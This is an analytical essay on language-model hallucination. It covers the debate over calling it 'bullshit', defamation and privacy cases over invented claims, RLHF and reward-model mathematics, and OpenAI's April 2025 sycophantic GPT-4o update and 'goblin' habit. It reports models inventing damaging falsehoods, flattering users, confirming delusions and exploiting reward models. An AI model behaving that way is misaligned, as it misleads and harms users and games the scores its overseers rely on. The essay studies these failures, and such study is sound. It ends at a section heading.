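The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater object to the word "hallucination". In a 2024 article they proposed replacing it with "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech by someone indifferent to whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a student bluffing about a book he hasn't read only wants to sound as if he has read it. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a blog post about the article, quotes Frankfurt's remark that bullshit "need not be false". Even when what he says is true, the bullshitter misrepresents his purpose in saying it.

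Hicks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Hard bullshit is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, while soft bullshit lacks that intention but is produced without concern for truth. They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. They argue that either it has no intentions, and so doesn't intend to convey truths, or its intentions come from its design, which is meant to produce convincing text rather than accurate text. They anticipate the objection that a rock doesn't care about truth either, and answer that a rock doesn't produce sentences that look like assertions.

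"ChatGPT is bullshit" is more tentative about whether the chatbot produces hard bullshit, which is speech intended to mislead people about the speaker's agenda. Developers select and refine a chatbot until it imitates human speech well, and some philosophers think such selection can give a thing something like a purpose. If so, ChatGPT's purpose is to pass for an ordinary speaker with beliefs, which would mislead people about its nature. That purpose seems doubtful for a product that its maker openly describes as a language model.

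They object to the word "hallucination" for three main reasons. It implies that the model perceives things, which it doesn't. It also implies that something unusual happens when an answer is false. Finally, it suggests that connecting the model to real sources would fix the problem, an approach they thought had mostly failed.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, give what is probably the best reply. They accept that an unconstrained model produces bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, meaning statements made without concern for truth. But developers fine-tune current models partly for truthfulness, so not everything these models produce is bullshit.

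Another difficulty is that the label "bullshit" applies to every output. Gunkel and Coghlan object that, on this account, a model's useful and correct comments on a draft are bullshit just as much as an invented reference is. Hicks and colleagues accept this because they think the model produces true and false outputs by the same process. But then evaluators can't use the word, as they use "hallucination", to separate a wrong date from a right one, and developers can't use it to identify which answers to improve.

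Training a model to abstain helps test the objection that models are indifferent to truth. Some models now often say that they don't know, which bluffers rarely do. When Gemini 4 Carbon doesn't give the right answer to a question on AA-Omniscience, it rarely gives a wrong one, whereas Fable 5.1 usually does. Whether Carbon answers or declines evidently depends on something related to whether its answer would be true.

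One could respond that Carbon is just pursuing a better score, like a student who leaves questions blank only because wrong answers lose marks. If indifference means having no inner concerns, then no training could remove it from a system that has none, any more than from a thermometer. The charge would then be true by definition and useless for comparing models. If indifference instead means that a system's outputs do not depend on what is true, then abstention training weakens the charge, and does so more for Carbon than for Fable 5.1.

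Since bullshit need not be false, the concept can also apply to text that is merely conventional. Wachter and colleagues start from Frankfurt and extend their criticism to answers that give only the most common view. They argue that a model tends to produce whatever appears most often in its training text, so frequency takes the place of evidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) also cites the concept and goes further by listing the "consensus illusion" as a type of hallucination, in which an answer presents one perspective and thereby implies that everybody agrees.

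The two applications criticise different things. Hicks and colleagues object to how the text is produced, so their criticism applies as much to a varied and accurate answer as to a false one. Critics of homogenized output object to the text itself, and a model could meet their objection by presenting several schools of thought fairly. This second criticism is easier to act on. But an answer that omits a minority view may be a good answer to a short question, and "hallucination" seems the wrong word for a true sentence that leaves something out.

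### The accuracy paradox

Li and colleagues accept that developers should reduce false answers, but they worry that making accuracy the main goal can conceal other harms or make them worse. They call this the "accuracy paradox".

The first objection is that people trust a model more as it becomes more accurate and check its answers less, so the remaining errors are more likely to go unnoticed. This can leave people worse off. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers in 1,000, and users check 90 per cent of its answers and catch every error in those they check. Ten errors go unnoticed. If a better model gives only 20 wrong answers in 1,000 but users check just 20 per cent, 16 errors go unnoticed.

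However, the effect occurs only if people check much less than before. In this example the number of errors falls to a fifth, so the share of unchecked answers has to grow more than fivefold before more errors get through. People who already checked fewer than four answers in five can't end up with more undetected errors, though each error might do more damage if they trusted the answers more. The paradox is therefore more plausible among careful professionals than among people who never checked much.

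Li and colleagues describe answers that are "not inaccurate" but still steer people. One user reported that ChatGPT recommended a nutrition programme, with a working link, during a conversation about sushi. An OpenAI engineer attributed such cases to hallucination. Whether or not he was right, the link and the product may both have been real, and a fact-check would then have found no error.

Finally, if regulators reward agreement with an accepted "ground truth", developers may prefer safe mainstream answers, even in history or politics, where informed people disagree. Models already tend to give similar answers, and Li and colleagues fear that a narrow standard of accuracy would reinforce this tendency.

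The evidence for the paradox is weaker than the argument for it. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, when it could tailor its arguments to the person, outperformed human persuaders in 64.4 per cent of cases. They also cite a study of 54 people in which those who wrote with a model showed lower brain connectivity and a weaker sense of owning their work. Both studies, as Li and colleagues describe them, examined the effects of using a model. A test of the paradox would need to compare a more accurate model with a less accurate one, and neither study did this.

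They argue that European rules rely too heavily on accuracy, but they also point out that the accuracy requirement in the EU's AI Act covers only high-risk systems. If they are right about its scope, the Act does not require accuracy of a chatbot in most of its everyday uses, so overregulation of accuracy can't yet have done much to make chatbots conventional.

Li and colleagues' proposals are more moderate than the word "paradox" suggests. They call accuracy necessary but insufficient, and they want models to express uncertainty and to abstain when appropriate. Kalai and colleagues want much the same, and they too criticise leaderboards that reward accuracy alone. The two groups still disagree about how much "hallucination" should cover. Li and colleagues include flattery, a subservient tone and worse answers to badly spelled questions. These are real faults, but a single hallucination rate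 that combined them with wrong dates would be very hard to interpret.

### Careless speech and a duty of truth

Wachter and colleagues keep such faults apart from hallucination by giving them their own name, "careless speech". They mean an answer to a factual prompt that an average user would reasonably take as fact and that has at least one of these faults:

- false or invented statements
- reliance on a single viewpoint or school of thought
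- missing context that the reader needs
- no indication of uncertainty
- no references
- references that the answer is not based on
- inaccurate summaries of the sources

In one of their examples, from December 2023, Bing's chatbot was asked why Boris Johnson had been indicted. Johnson had never been indicted, but the chatbot cited a scandal as the reason and linked to a *Financial Times* story about his and Donald Trump's troubles. The link made the answer look better supported than it was.

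Wachter and colleagues worry less about obvious inventions than about small mistakes and oversimplifications that only an expert would notice. Each may do little harm, but the researchers expect many of them to erode shared knowledge over time. They found few duties to tell the truth in European law, and most of these apply only to particular professions, sectors or state bodies. They therefore propose a new legal duty for companies that provide models to align the models with reliable sources and make those sources more representative.

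A duty of this kind would cover harms with no individual victim, and it would be difficult to enforce. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that careless speech is not an objective concept and that people can reasonably disagree about examples. A court would have to decide, for instance, how many traditions an answer about philosophy should mention. Taken literally, the item on references would also count against correct answers that lack a citation, as Norman and colleagues' definition of hallucination does.

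### What regulators and courts have decided

For now, people who object to an invented statement about themselves have to rely on older laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have it corrected. The Austrian campaign group noyb has used the regulation against OpenAI at least twice.

The first complaint, in April 2024, was about a wrong birth date. TRT World's *Austrian group slams ChatGPT for 'uncorrectable errors'* reports that the date was for Max Schrems, noyb's founder, and that OpenAI told him it could not correct or erase it. Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly accused innocent man of murdering his children* reports that the company claimed it could only block the information on certain prompts.

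The second complaint was much more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. It said he had been sentenced to 21 years in prison for murdering two of his sons and trying to murder the third, and it correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. Noyb filed the complaint in March 2025. TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint* reports that noyb wanted the Norwegian authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and fine-tune the model. In October 2026, Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* reported that Ireland's Data Protection Commission was handling the complaint, so it had gone at least a year and a half without a decision.

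By the time noyb announced the complaint, OpenAI had given ChatGPT access to web search, and the chatbot no longer described Holmen as a murderer. This supports the idea that a model needs to check its output against something outside its own statistics, and suggests that Hicks and colleagues gave up on real sources too early. Noyb objects that the false information is still in the system. That is hard to verify, because a model has no entry for Holmen that someone could look up and amend. Li and colleagues argue that the right to correction assumes such an entry.

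Canada's privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts found that OpenAI broke privacy laws. Much of their finding concerns the collection of personal data without consent. They also criticised OpenAI for doing too little to acknowledge that some answers were inaccurate, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*. OpenAI agreed to explain more clearly how users can challenge an answer's accuracy, but this doesn't guarantee a correction.

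A defamation claim requires a false and damaging statement published to a third party, and usually some degree of fault by the publisher. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, an American radio host sued after ChatGPT told a user that he had embezzled money from a gun-rights organisation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies* gives two of the court's reasons: OpenAI's warnings meant that a reasonable reader would not take the answer as a statement of fact, and the company had not been negligent, because an expert testified that it led the industry in trying to reduce such mistakes.

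The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has got further with his lawsuit against Google. He alleges that its AI products claimed he had committed sexual assault, shot a man and abused a wife who does not exist. Google does not contend that the statements are true. A Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) reports. She postponed deciding what effect Google's warnings had, because it was not yet established which warnings the readers had received.

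At this stage, Delaware law requires only that the alleged facts be conceivable, so the judge's ruling is not a finding that Google defamed Starbuck. One of those alleged facts is that Google's AI put the number of people who had received false statements about him at 2,843,917. Google replied that Starbuck could not reasonably call the system unreliable and then rely on its figure. The judge accepted that the figure might be right. But unless the system had access to records of other people's conversations, the number is most likely another hallucination.

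American public figures also have to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Calvert (2026) calls Starbuck's theory for proving this "sensational" in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, a commentary on what happens when a chatbot "allegedly rats out its maker". Reckless disregard sounds a lot like Frankfurt's indifference, but courts look for it in the people who run the company, so they don't have to decide whether software can care about anything.

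A German court has given less weight to warnings. Google's AI-generated search summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams, apparently by confusing them with other companies. *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes the temporary injunction that the Regional Court of Munich issued. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because none of the linked pages made the connection. Google argued that users could check the links and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse the person who made it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions, in a ruling that Wachter and colleagues took as a model for their proposed duty.

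Two newer American lawsuits involve distortion rather than invention. A court found that Sergii Grybniak had sold crypto assets without the required registration, but it did not find fraud, and he later settled without admitting or denying the regulator's allegations. He has sued Google and X over AI outputs stating that a federal court found he had committed securities fraud. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counts these as the eighth and ninth such claims in American courts. The AI outputs resemble what Li and colleagues fear, a misleading whole made of mostly accurate pieces. But an ordinary accuracy check would find the problem if the checker read the court's ruling instead of just confirming that it existed.

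The Georgia and Munich courts disagreed about what a reader may expect. If a warning means that nobody should take a chatbot's answer as fact, then a false answer doesn't violate what readers may expect. The Munich court's position seems more realistic for a summary that opens by confirming that a company is known for "dubious business practices". Readers who see a general warning know that some answers are wrong, but they have no specific reason to doubt that summary.

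### When invention is wanted

A rule against making things up would stop novelists from doing their work and hamper scientists looking for new explanations. Models trained never to assert what they can't support may likewise lose something that users value. Li and colleagues make a political version of this objection, arguing that some ideas work as "useful social fictions" and that a model which defined equality only through measured gaps in income or education would miss equality's role as an ideal. But "people deserve equal treatment" states an ideal rather than reporting on incomes, so a fact-checker would have no reason to mark it wrong.

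There is some evidence of a benefit in fiction. Li and colleagues cite a study by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in which 293 authors wrote stories with and without a model's help. The stories written with help were individually more fluent but significantly more alike as a group. The study measured assistance with fiction in general, so it does not establish that a tendency to state falsehoods made the model a better assistant. A model could in principle invent freely in a story while abstaining on questions of fact.

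A set of scientific hypotheses can be useful even if most of them are wrong. Suppose a chemist asks for 20 possible explanations of a result, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being right. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A factual benchmark would give the list a low score, but the chemist might find it valuable if the explanations were inexpensive to test. If the 20 suggestions were variations on one idea, however, the probability could be close to 5 per cent, so a lack of variety may be a worse fault here than inaccuracy.

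The usual reply is that invention counts as hallucination only when the text presents it as fact. Norman and colleagues limit their definition to unhedged statements, and Wachter and colleagues limit careless speech to factual prompts. Jansen draws a similar line in data-protection law, where an invented statement's status as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. If the chemist asked for a guess, the model's suggestion is therefore not an error, but an invented experiment cited to support it is.

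This answers most of the objection, but it means that a single policy on abstention won't suit every request. A model that abstained whenever it was less than 75 per cent confident would give the chemist none of the 20 explanations. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question, which would allow for this because a user who wants guesses could set it at zero.

Some requests call for both invention and fact. In August 2023, ChatGPT wrote a pirate-style biography of one of the three Oxford researchers and got his place of birth wrong. Wachter and colleagues count this as careless speech, and they are probably right, because a reader would expect the pirate's manner to be invented but not the birthplace.

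## How evaluation and fine-tuning keep correcting a model's text

A developer who lets a model invent a pirate's manner but not his birthplace still has to teach the model that distinction. Someone must write it down, and people or software must then apply it to thousands of answers. A training procedure uses their judgments to change the model, and tests indicate whether the changes worked. After release, users find other faults and the process starts again.

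Chatbots often open their answers with "Certainly", which Kalai and colleagues mention as a flaw that is easy to correct. Suppose a company finds that its chatbot opens 30 per cent of its answers with "Certainly!" and 20 per cent with "Great question!", and starts the other half with the answer itself (these figures are invented). Both openings are harmless, but users complain that they are tiresome.

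### Writing the standard down

The company first has to decide what it wants instead. Some developers record these decisions in a behaviour specification, a written statement of how their models should respond. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes it as covering conflicting instructions, risky situations, sensitive topics, and defaults for honesty, factuality, personality and style. A rule about stock openings would therefore appear in the same document as rules about dangerous requests.

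OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes combining background values with explicit rules, which the company revises as it learns from users. Values and rules make up for each other's weaknesses. A value such as "Be direct" covers openings that nobody thought to list, but two raters may apply it differently. They can easily check a rule such as "Do not begin with 'Certainly'", though a model could obey it by switching to "Of course!"

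*Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that OpenAI has put the Model Spec in the public domain and published prompts that it uses to test compliance. This is an improvement on the position of Hristova and colleagues, who had to infer ChatGPT's rules from its edits to Joyce. In pilot studies, OpenAI also asked about 1,000 people outside the company to review model behaviour and propose rules. It made some changes as a result, though it concedes that the studies do not yet reflect broad perspectives. Whether a company should set such rules for so many people is a separate dispute.

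A specification has no effect until someone uses it to train or test a model. The first version of the Model Spec appeared in 2024, but Guo and Wolfe did not announce their suite of tests for how well models follow it until March 2026.

### Turning preferences into scores

RLHF takes advantage of the fact that most people can easily choose between two openings, even though they would struggle to define a good one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he still updates, divides the method into three steps. The developer first trains a model to answer users' questions, then collects people's preferences and fits a reward model to them, and finally trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

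In the second step, raters typically see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives the usual formula, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

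If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. A lead of one point raises it to 73 per cent, two points to 88 and three points to 95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it, and a score on its own has no meaning.

The developer fits the reward model by reducing the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the rater's choice. If a rater prefers a plain opening to "Certainly!", the loss is 0.69 when the reward model scores the two equally, 0.13 when it scores the plain opening two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores it two points lower. Training therefore adjusts the reward model most where its scores contradict the raters' choices.

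A single score can't represent every pattern of preference. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the formula allows only transitive preferences: if people prefer A to B and B to C, they must also prefer A to C. Individuals' preferences are mostly transitive, but a group's may not be. For example, three raters might rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best the reward model can do is score all three answers equally, as it would if the raters had no preference.

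### Raising the score without wrecking the model

The developer now fine-tunes the language model to earn high scores, but with a penalty for departing from the model it started with:

objective = average reward − β × KL(new model, earlier model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the average of the logarithm of (new probability ÷ old probability) over all possible answers, weighted by their new probabilities, and it is zero if the probabilities have not changed. The number β sets the size of the penalty for departing from the old probabilities.

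The penalty exists because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores for very different text are unreliable. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it as a way to keep the language model's answers close to those the reward model learned from. Without it, training could lead the language model to produce the high-scoring gibberish that Resnik mentions.

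The objective has an exact solution, which *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) states as follows:

new probability = old probability × e^(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the example, suppose the reward model gives plain openings a score of 1 and the others a score of 0, and the developer sets β to 0.5.

| Opening | Old probability | Reward | Old × e^(reward ÷ 0.5) | New probability |
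|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the point | 0.5 | 1 | 3.69 | 0.88 |
| "Certainly!" | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| "Great question!" | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Here Z is 4.19, the total of the fourth column. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows why no other set of probabilities does better. The objective equals β log Z minus β times the divergence between the new model and the solution above. Since β log Z is fixed and a divergence is never negative, the objective is highest when the divergence is zero and the new model matches the solution.

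The solution achieves a higher objective than either alternative. Leaving the model unchanged gives an average reward of 0.5 with no penalty, for an objective of 0.50. Always going straight to the point gives a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.35, for an objective of 0.65. The solution gives a reward of 0.88 and a penalty of 0.16, for an objective of 0.72.

The result depends heavily on the developer's choice of β. At β = 2, the share of plain openings would rise only to 62 per cent, and at β = 0.1 the other two would almost disappear. Because the formula multiplies the old probabilities, answers the earlier model hardly ever wrote are hard to promote. With β at 0.5, an answer that started at one in 10,000 would have to score about 4.6 points higher than every other answer to reach a probability of 50 per cent. This fits Lambert's remark that RLHF needs a strong starting point.

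"Certainly!" still opens 7 per cent of answers, so the company may want another round. If that round starts from the corrected model, the penalty measures departure from that model rather than from the original. A second round with the same rewards would reduce "Certainly!" to about 1 per cent. Several modest corrections can therefore add up to a change that the penalty would have discouraged in a single round.

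In practice, training only approaches the solution, since nobody can list every possible answer to a question. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on raters' choices. This method uses the formula in reverse to get an answer's reward from its old and new probabilities, and Z cancels out in a comparison of two answers to the same question. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, its main drawback is that it can learn only from preferences, while other methods can use any reward, such as one from a program that checks a sum.

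### What raters' scores miss

In the mathematics, the raters' choices are the standard. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested what influences those choices. They collected 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, and another group gave it an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers then calculated how much each kind of error lowered the score.

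Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request lowered them much less. This is probably because refusals are easy to spot, while factual errors take effort to find. Workers agreed closely about refusals (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and less closely about factual errors (0.64).

Hosking and colleagues also included answers to the wrong question. As expected, workers rated these as less relevant. But they also rated them as less factual, even though they had been told to judge facts in absolute terms, and answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Their poor overall impression of an answer had apparently affected how they rated its specific qualities.

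In a second experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the answers for factual errors themselves. The crowdworkers missed many of these errors, and missed more in the authoritative answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

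Overall scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. This doesn't show that raters reward a confident tone for its own sake, because better answers may simply seem more assertive, as Hosking and colleagues admit. The instruction to be cautious also raised refusals from 3.5 to 24 per cent, which would have lowered the scores of cautious answers whatever raters thought of their tone. The experiment on missed errors is stronger evidence because it excluded refusals.

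Their evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is weaker still, and they call it preliminary. They found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality. But the two models differ in many ways, Command was also trained on preference scores, and two of the researchers, Blunsom and Bartolo, worked at Cohere.

These models are several generations old, but the problem persists. Lambert still lists a bias toward length among the complications of RLHF, and OpenAI said in 2025 that feedback from users can favour agreeable answers. Lambert also gives a reason not to dismiss style as superficial. Asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then went on to Jeb Bush, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3, a fine-tuned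 model, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped. Both named the right president, but only Tülu 3's answer was useful, so a rater who preferred it on style alone would have been right.

Training can push a useful preference too far, a problem researchers call over-optimization. Having human raters check every stage is expensive, so Gao and colleagues (2023) used a large reward model in their place. If a language model's score keeps rising on the reward model it trains against but falls on the large one, it has begun to exploit the difference between them.

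### Models as judges

Human ratings are also slow, so developers increasingly use language models as judges. Each judge is an ordinary model that receives written instructions, a question, one or two answers and a list of criteria, and then gives a verdict. Lambert treats such a judge as a kind of reward model, but its standard is much easier to change. To penalise "Certainly!", the company could add a sentence to the instructions, whereas a conventional reward model would need new examples from raters.

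The criteria can come directly from a behaviour specification. In 2022, Anthropic introduced one such method, Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles. Kalai and colleagues list AI feedback among the methods that have reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

A judge model shares the weaknesses of human raters, though. A bias toward long, fluent answers can distort its verdicts, just as it can distort hallucination benchmarks. And if the judge shares training data with the model it judges, the two may have learned the same falsehoods, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement with an independent expert.

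### Teaching a model about things it does not know

Judges, reward models and chatbots all encounter subjects on which they have learned almost nothing. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that fine-tuning determines how models respond in these cases. When a fine-tuning example contains an unfamiliar question, the model struggles to learn the right answer, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what sort of answer such questions usually get. They call this an intelligent "blind guess", and they predicted that a model would guess in the same way when a user asks something equally unfamiliar.

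They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. One experiment used multiple-choice questions with options A to D, selected so that the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C, while the answers to familiar questions covered all four letters equally. As new questions became less familiar, the model came closer to splitting its probability evenly between B and C. When the answers to the unfamiliar examples also covered all four letters, the model moved toward an even four-way split.

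The experiment with trivia questions is more useful to developers. One copy of the model learned from the right answer to every question, including those it did not know, and it gave more wrong answers as new questions became less familiar. Another copy learned to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more often as new questions became less familiar. A third copy learned from the same number of "I don't know" answers, placed at random, and it abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. The difference between the last two copies therefore came from which questions had the abstentions.

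A careful human expert can therefore teach a model to make things up, even if every example the expert writes is true. If the model had no way of knowing the answers, it learns to respond to unfamiliar questions with confident detail. Kalai and colleagues cite a related result by Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in which fine-tuning on new information first reduced hallucinations and then increased them.

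Rewards had the same effect as examples. Kang and colleagues gave the model 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options scored −1.75 points on average (0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3). When they also deducted 3 points for abstaining, guessing was the better policy and the model increasingly guessed. When abstaining scored 0, the model increasingly abstained. Under this second scheme, answering has a positive expected score only if the model is more than 60 per cent likely to be right, so the scheme is a form of the threshold scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend for benchmarks.

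Reward models also learned a default score for unfamiliar answers. If all the unfamiliar answers in their training examples were correct, that score was high, even for false answers. A language model trained against those scores would be rewarded for inventing facts. Kang and colleagues therefore built what they call a conservative reward model, using training examples written by Llama 2 7B. Llama's answers on unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong, so they got low scores. The standard reward model was trained on answers by GPT-3.5, many of which were correct on subjects unfamiliar to Llama. The table gives the percentage of facts that were true in the final models' biographies and plot summaries.

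| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 47 | 45 |
| RL with the standard reward model | 53 | 54 |
| RL with the conservative reward model | 64 | 80 |

When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the model trained only on example answers described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with conservative rewards called it a series of short films featuring puppets. The second answer is vaguer, but the models trained with conservative rewards generally stated as many true facts as the others and far fewer false ones.

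The result is better supported than the explanation for it. The conservative reward model was trained on Llama's answers and then scored Llama's answers, while the standard one was trained on another model's. Some of the gain could come from this match rather than from caution about unfamiliar subjects. The researchers also used FActScore both to label the reward models' training examples and to grade the final answers, so any mistakes it makes would have carried over from the labels to the grades.

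### The flattering update of April 2025

After correcting a model, the company has to decide whether to release it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how it got this decision wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users reported that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions.

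OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year. It tests many small changes separately, then combines them into an update. The April update was meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Its changes included a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

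For example, suppose an honest answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest answer has the higher combined score, 0.94 to 0.63. If that weight falls to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.64, even though the scores on each signal are unchanged.

The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Results were generally good on the standard tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety evaluations concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, and it used its evaluations for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, not to block releases. None of the tests that a new version had to pass measured sycophancy. The only warning came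 from expert testers who talked to the model at length. Some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the good results and released the update.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec had an entire section against sycophancy, so the failure was not due to the lack of a written rule. But the rewards partly contradicted the rule, and no test enforced it. As with Bing's chatbot in 2023, good average ratings had hidden the problem.

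By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator compared system prompts from before and after the withdrawal and claimed to have found wording that could have caused the flattery. The difference he found may be the change OpenAI made on Sunday night. The old wording could still have contributed, but OpenAI attributes the problem mainly to training.

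OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It added that one default personality can't suit the 500 million people who use ChatGPT every week. That is true but irrelevant, since OpenAI did not claim that a large minority of them wanted their delusions confirmed. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, welcomed OpenAI's later, fuller account and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage. The comparison is generous in one respect, because engineers usually find the cause of an outage by reproducing it, whereas OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no test in which it removed one change at a time.

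The company promised to add sycophancy tests, to let some users try updates early, and to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when trials with users looked good. This last commitment probably matters more than the new tests. Kalai and colleagues argue that a single evaluation can fix the overuse of "Certainly" because starting an answer with that word hardly affects any other score. Flattery does raise other scores, because users give flattering answers a thumbs-up and prefer them to others, so a sycophancy test only helps if the company is willing to let it override those scores.

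### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit closest to "Certainly". Its models began putting goblins and gremlins into metaphors with GPT-5.1, launched in November 2025. Users complained at the time that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had come across a few of the creatures asked colleagues to include both words in the investigation. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

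At first nobody thought the problem was serious. After the next big increase, with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, or roughly 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which explained some of this but not the growth from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward for being nerdy favoured the outputs with the creatures in 76.2 per cent of the datasets checked. By the formula above, even a bonus of 0.2 points, with β at 0.1, multiplies the odds that an output mentions a goblin by more than seven.

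But that reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, and a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with the prompt and without it, and concluded that the habit had spread from prompted answers to unprompted ones. The company describes a loop in which rewarded answers mention goblins, developers reuse some of those answers as fine-tuning examples, and the model then mentions goblins more often. A search of the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5 found many that mentioned goblins.

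This explanation is plausible, but the parallel rise does not prove it, because some other part of the training could have increased both. The direct test would be to train the same model without the Nerdy reward, but OpenAI's account gives no figures for such a test. GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy setting, used the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did outside that setting, as one would expect if the habit was by then in the training examples.

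OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training before these changes, so the company also added a line to the instructions for Codex, telling the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or various other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that people noticed this line before OpenAI had explained it. An instruction like this suppresses the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command for anyone who wanted to delete the instruction.

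Ordinary rating is badly suited to catching such a habit. A rater who compares two answers sees at most a goblin or two, and OpenAI says that a single one could be harmless or even charming. The problem is how often goblins appear, which becomes visible only by counting across thousands of answers. A simple evaluation can deal with a verbal habit, as Kalai and colleagues rightly say, but only if someone knows which word to count. In this case, finding the word took user complaints and a researcher who had happened to see a few goblins in the model's answers. OpenAI's search of the GPT-5.5 examples also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which a goblin count would have missed, while most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

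## Whether continual correction is quality assurance or control of speech

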